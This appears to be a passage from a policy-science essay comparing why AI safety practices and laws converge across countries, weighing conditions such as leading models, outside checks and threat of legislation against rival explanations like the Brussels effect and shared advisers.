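Some practices converged across countries without any law requiring it, while others still differed despite a law. The table compares the nine European and AI cases. Its last column uses Pollitt's four levels: talk, decisions, actions and results.

| Case | Who had to change | What they shared | Who checked | What backed it | What became alike |
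|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Ministries that draft laws | A name and a general principle | OECD reviewers, later some domestic bodies | Mostly nothing; loans or EU entry in a few countries | Talk and formal decisions, but not the depth of analysis |
| National AI institutes | Governments | The idea of an institute, British software | Nobody | Nothing | Decisions to create one, but few activities |
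| Environmental standards | Governments | Policies, instruments and limits | The Commission for EU law, OECD reviewers | EU law for some measures, nothing for others | Decisions, though less on exact limits; actions not measured |
| International network of institutes | Teams that test models | Test methods and guidance | Partner teams in joint tests | Nothing | Talk, and some actions during joint tests |
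| European Employment Strategy | Governments | Targets and guidelines | The Commission and other governments | Recommendations without penalties | Talk |
| Voluntary codes for AI developers | Companies | Promises, an outline for safety frameworks | Outside researchers | Reputation | Talk, and some decisions to publish |
| Mutual recognition of goods | Officials who admit imports | Acceptance of foreign rules, with no common rule | Courts and the Commission | EU treaty law | Very little, by design |
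| Securities regulators | National regulators | Detailed standards | A panel of members, later ESMA | Accounting law behind the standards; from 2011, a duty to comply or explain | Decisions, and actions in part |
| AI laws | Legislatures, and through them developers | The duty to write a safety framework | The EU's AI Office, state authorities | Fines in most places | Decisions in part; too early for actions |

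The useful differences between the cases are in decisions and actions. Nearly all the cases have shared talk, and there is no good evidence in any of them that results became alike.

Five conditions might explain why some cases converged and others did not: a clear leading model, frequent contact between officials, ease of adoption, practices that outsiders can check, and a credible threat of binding rules. Nine cases are too few to compare the importance of these conditions, especially as several often occur together. But a single case can show that a condition is not enough to produce convergence, or that countries can converge without it.

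### Models, meetings, costs and checks

A leading example seems to help standards converge if it is specific. The securities standards consisted of separate items that a country either had or had not written into its national rules, and New York's legislators could work from California's finished text. The AI institutes fit this condition worst. Britain's institute was the obvious example, and Britain helped other governments set up theirs, but those governments mostly took the general idea and built quite different bodies.

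Holzinger and Knill argue that a broadly defined model is easier to adopt because each country can fit it to its existing institutions. A vague model can therefore spread quickly while countries' practices remain different, whereas a precise one is likely to meet more resistance.

The safety frameworks that AI developers publish are still rather vague as templates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies describe similar methods but differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they test, and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. Some plan to delete a dangerous model's weights, while others plan only to pause development.

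Frequent contact was associated with the adoption of impact assessment, environmental policies and securities standards. The European Employment Strategy fits this pattern least well. Its officials compared plans and reviewed one another's work year after year, yet EU countries' spending on active labour market measures became slightly less alike. What officials do when they meet may matter more than how often they meet. The AI institutes' teams had to explain why the same test gave different scores, which is hard to do without at least one team changing its method.

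The best evidence on the burden of compliance comes from American state bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine texts on advanced AI: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers are to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. Leading companies were already doing much of this.

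States converged less on duties that cost more to meet. None of the newer state bills repeats the shutdown requirement from California's vetoed 2024 bill. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York's legislators also dropped it. But a recently approved Illinois bill kept it, so cost does not always decide whether a duty survives.

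Among the nine cases, environmental standards fit the low-cost condition worst, because nearly every country adopted heavy-metal limits that were expensive for industry. But a government can pass a strict limit at little cost if inspectors are lenient, as they reportedly were in Hungary. Low cost may therefore be better at explaining which standards governments adopt than how strictly they enforce them.

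The securities case, where a panel graded compliance with each item of a standard, best supports the idea that outside checks help standards converge. The impact assessment case supports it least, because most published assessments stayed shallow. Assessments were better in France and the Czech Republic, where a domestic body could act on a bad one. Publicity seems to achieve little when the people who find a fault can't do anything about it. Researchers also grade AI developers' frameworks in public, but the leading companies have loosened their promises.

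### The shadow of hierarchy

Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, use "hierarchy" to mean decisions by legislatures and executives. The prospect of such decisions can influence voluntary arrangements. Legislators threaten to pass a law or offer an inducement, and companies change their behaviour to avoid the law or obtain the benefit.

The effect depends on how likely companies think the law is to pass. Suppose a company expects a new law to cost it €10 million, and a voluntary programme that would certainly prevent the law costs €3 million. If the company thinks the law has a 50 per cent chance of passing, its expected loss is €5 million and the programme is worth the money. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is only €2 million, and the company would do better to wait.

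Héritier and Lehmkuhl summarise a study of two European industries that regulated themselves because they feared legislation. Makers of PVC, a common plastic, feared a new law, and paper companies feared a stricter one. But the Commission's environment department wanted legislation while its enterprise department preferred self-regulation, and this disagreement made the threat of legislation less credible.

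The Commission also did little to supervise the companies afterwards. The plastics programme was ineffective, while in the paper industry strong market incentives made up for the lack of supervision. A threat can therefore lead companies to make promises they do not keep, unless they expect someone to act when they break them.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl judge success by the decisions participants make and the first steps they take to carry them out, such as spending money or hiring staff. They leave out long-term changes in behaviour, so they offer less evidence about results.

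The international network of AI institutes fits the threat condition worst. Nobody threatened the three teams in its first joint test, yet they brought their maths scores much closer together within two months. A threat probably matters more when the change costs money or limits what a company can sell.

*Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012), a study of freight containers, found that a threat can even do harm. In the 1990s, European transport companies used many incompatible container designs. A group of firms that combined rail and road transport worked on a common standard in CEN, a European standards body. In 1997 they reached preliminary agreement on a container that could hold up to 33 pallets, while the comparable international container held 25.

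In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the design officially and hinted that it might later subsidise or require its use. Companies found the threat credible, and road hauliers, barge operators and shipping lines that had stayed away from the talks joined them to change the standard or stop it. CEN never held a vote. Opponents also lobbied the European Parliament and national governments, and the Commission withdrew its proposal in 2008.

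Meyer argues that a small group of like-minded firms can agree fairly easily, and that a threat of legislation removes this advantage by giving everyone else a reason to take part. The threat also gives opponents more places to block an agreement. And some companies would welcome a law that favoured their own technology, so not all of them want to avoid legislation.

This case is a good objection to treating a credible threat as sufficient, but the standard might have failed without a threat. Six years after the preliminary agreement, the industry had still not adopted the standard. Some opponents also reasonably complained that many barges could carry only three of the new containers side by side instead of four.

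The idea is also hard to apply to convergence between countries, because Héritier and Lehmkuhl ask whether a threat makes self-regulation work, not whether it makes countries alike. In the European cases, the Commission could propose the same law for every member state, whereas AI developers face different threats from the EU, the US federal government and US states. Héritier and Lehmkuhl expect a group to escape control more easily when it answers to several authorities that want different things.

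This may already be happening in the United States. CSIS notes that President Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so developers have some reason to doubt those laws will last. The EU's threat is more consistent. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, companies that show compliance by other means may face closer scrutiny than those that use the EU code. This gives developers from many countries, but not their governments, a reason to adopt the same text.

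### Other reasons AI practice may look alike

AI practices can also converge without best-practice transfer, and several causes can act at once. Busch and Jörgens (2005), in *The international sources of policy convergence*, studied the spread of six environmental policies and expected different causes to matter at different times.

One rival explanation is that a few developers do the same thing everywhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's safety framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It includes California's measure of catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and also covers harmful manipulation, which is in the EU code but not in the American bills. Because OpenAI publishes the same document for California and Europe, a researcher who compared its frameworks for the two would find perfect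 agreement.

Researchers could test whether multinational developers produced the similarity by comparing what governments ask of companies that operate in only one country. If the similarity disappears, the multinationals probably produced it, because governments that had learned from one another should ask similar things of their local companies too.

Convergence may also result from dependence on American models and methods. Most of the leading developers are American, and the international network's guidance draws more on NIST than on any other source. An institute might use an American method without having judged it the best, because it needs access to American models or because its staff know no other method.

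Researchers could test this with Chinese open-weight models, which an institute can examine without American consent. If an institute also chose American methods for those models, the need for access would not explain the choice. Researchers could also watch what happens when the American government drops a method for political reasons. Dependent institutes would probably drop it too, while institutes that had chosen the method on its merits should keep it. Dependence cannot be the whole explanation, since the American institute also built its test agents on British software.

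The third rival explanation is the "Brussels effect", Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes two forms of it. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules to all their products because separate versions would cost more. In the de jure form, other governments use EU law as a template. The EU's 2018 data protection law spread both ways. Apple and Google applied its standards worldwide, and it inspired laws in California and Brazil.

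The de facto effect requires a market that companies are unwilling to leave, regulators able to enforce strict rules, and a product that companies can't cheaply make in separate versions for Europe and elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) assessed the prospects for both effects before the EU adopted the AI Act. Crum describes them as particularly confident about the Act's influence abroad.

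Early evidence that the EU AI Act influences companies outside the EU is limited. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on data that the Thomson Reuters Foundation collected from 2,973 companies. Only 13 per cent have a formal AI governance framework, and 53 per cent of those companies cite the Act. Of the companies that cite it, 47 per cent have their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 96 companies (2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47), or 3 per cent of the sample.

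Citing a law also doesn't show that a company changed its practice. Hajdari first says that the companies outside the EU have no legal duty to follow the Act, but later explains that it binds foreign firms whose systems people use in the EU. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, rightly treats this legal reach as a separate effect. A Californian company that follows EU law to sell in France is meeting a legal duty, and may act differently at home.

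Some American companies have changed only their European services in response to EU digital rules, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* A company that carried out a duty found only in EU law on a model it did not offer in Europe would be better evidence of a de facto Brussels effect. OpenAI's written framework comes close by including harmful manipulation, but the company calls its approach to that risk exploratory. Evidence of best-practice transfer would appear in what officials require of companies, including those with no European customers.

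Common shocks are the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because every government can see the same new AI model. But a common shock explains why governments all respond better than it explains why their responses match in detail. In Holzinger and Knill's example of a rainstorm, some people open umbrellas, while others put on hats or look for shelter. A researcher who counts any reaction to the rain as similar will find more convergence than one who counts only umbrellas.

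Arbitrary details are therefore good evidence of copying. California and New York both kept the computing threshold from President Biden's order, although nothing in the technology requires that number. The EU's lower threshold covers many more models. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen more between the two. A shared number doesn't show that officials thought the original rule had worked. To show that, researchers would need records of officials comparing alternatives, or rejecting part of a foreign law after studying it.

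CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains the similarity of AI rules and gives more weight to shared advisers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of another of the code's working groups and co-wrote a report for California's governor. The same few companies also lobbied in both California and the EU.

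This explanation is plausible, and closer to the horizontal account than the others, since experts who work out a solution together can take it back to their own countries. Researchers could test it by looking for similar rules in countries where these advisers played no part. But CSIS's comparison provides little evidence about agreement between governments, because seven of its nine texts are American. One of the seven is Anthropic's proposal, which the company wrote to influence such laws.

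### Is convergence desirable?

Governments that converge too early may all make the same mistake. Crum argues that AI's risks are less certain than those of earlier digital technologies, which favours the experimental approach that Sabel and Zeitlin defended for European employment policy. Crum also cites Almada and Radu, who think EU product safety law, the model for the AI Act, is poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights. If they are right, a successful Brussels effect would spread that weakness to other countries.

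The same argument applies to testing. Suppose three institutes each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If they all use the same method, with the same blind spot, that chance stays at 20 per cent, and three matching results would make everyone more confident than they should be. In practice the chance would fall between the two, because evaluators read the same research and often use the same software.

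But tests whose results can't be compared also hide risk. Suppose Britain reports that a model solved 36 per cent of its hacking tasks, and Canada reports 20 per cent on different tasks. Readers can't tell whether Canada's tasks were harder, its team gave up sooner, or the developer had improved the safeguards between tests. The developer can quote the lower figure. If only one institute gives a warning, it is also easy to dismiss when nobody knows how that institute's test differs from the others.

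The reply is convincing about how institutes report their work, but it doesn't follow that they should all run the same tests. They could record their settings in a common format, run a small set of shared tasks to see how their teams compare, and keep the rest of their tests different. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) similarly argues that Europe should encourage developers to write safety reports that regulators elsewhere can also interpret and accept.

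The risk of a leak rises with each institute that holds the shared tasks, even if the set is small. If a developer trained its model on leaked tasks, the model would get a misleadingly high score in every country at once.
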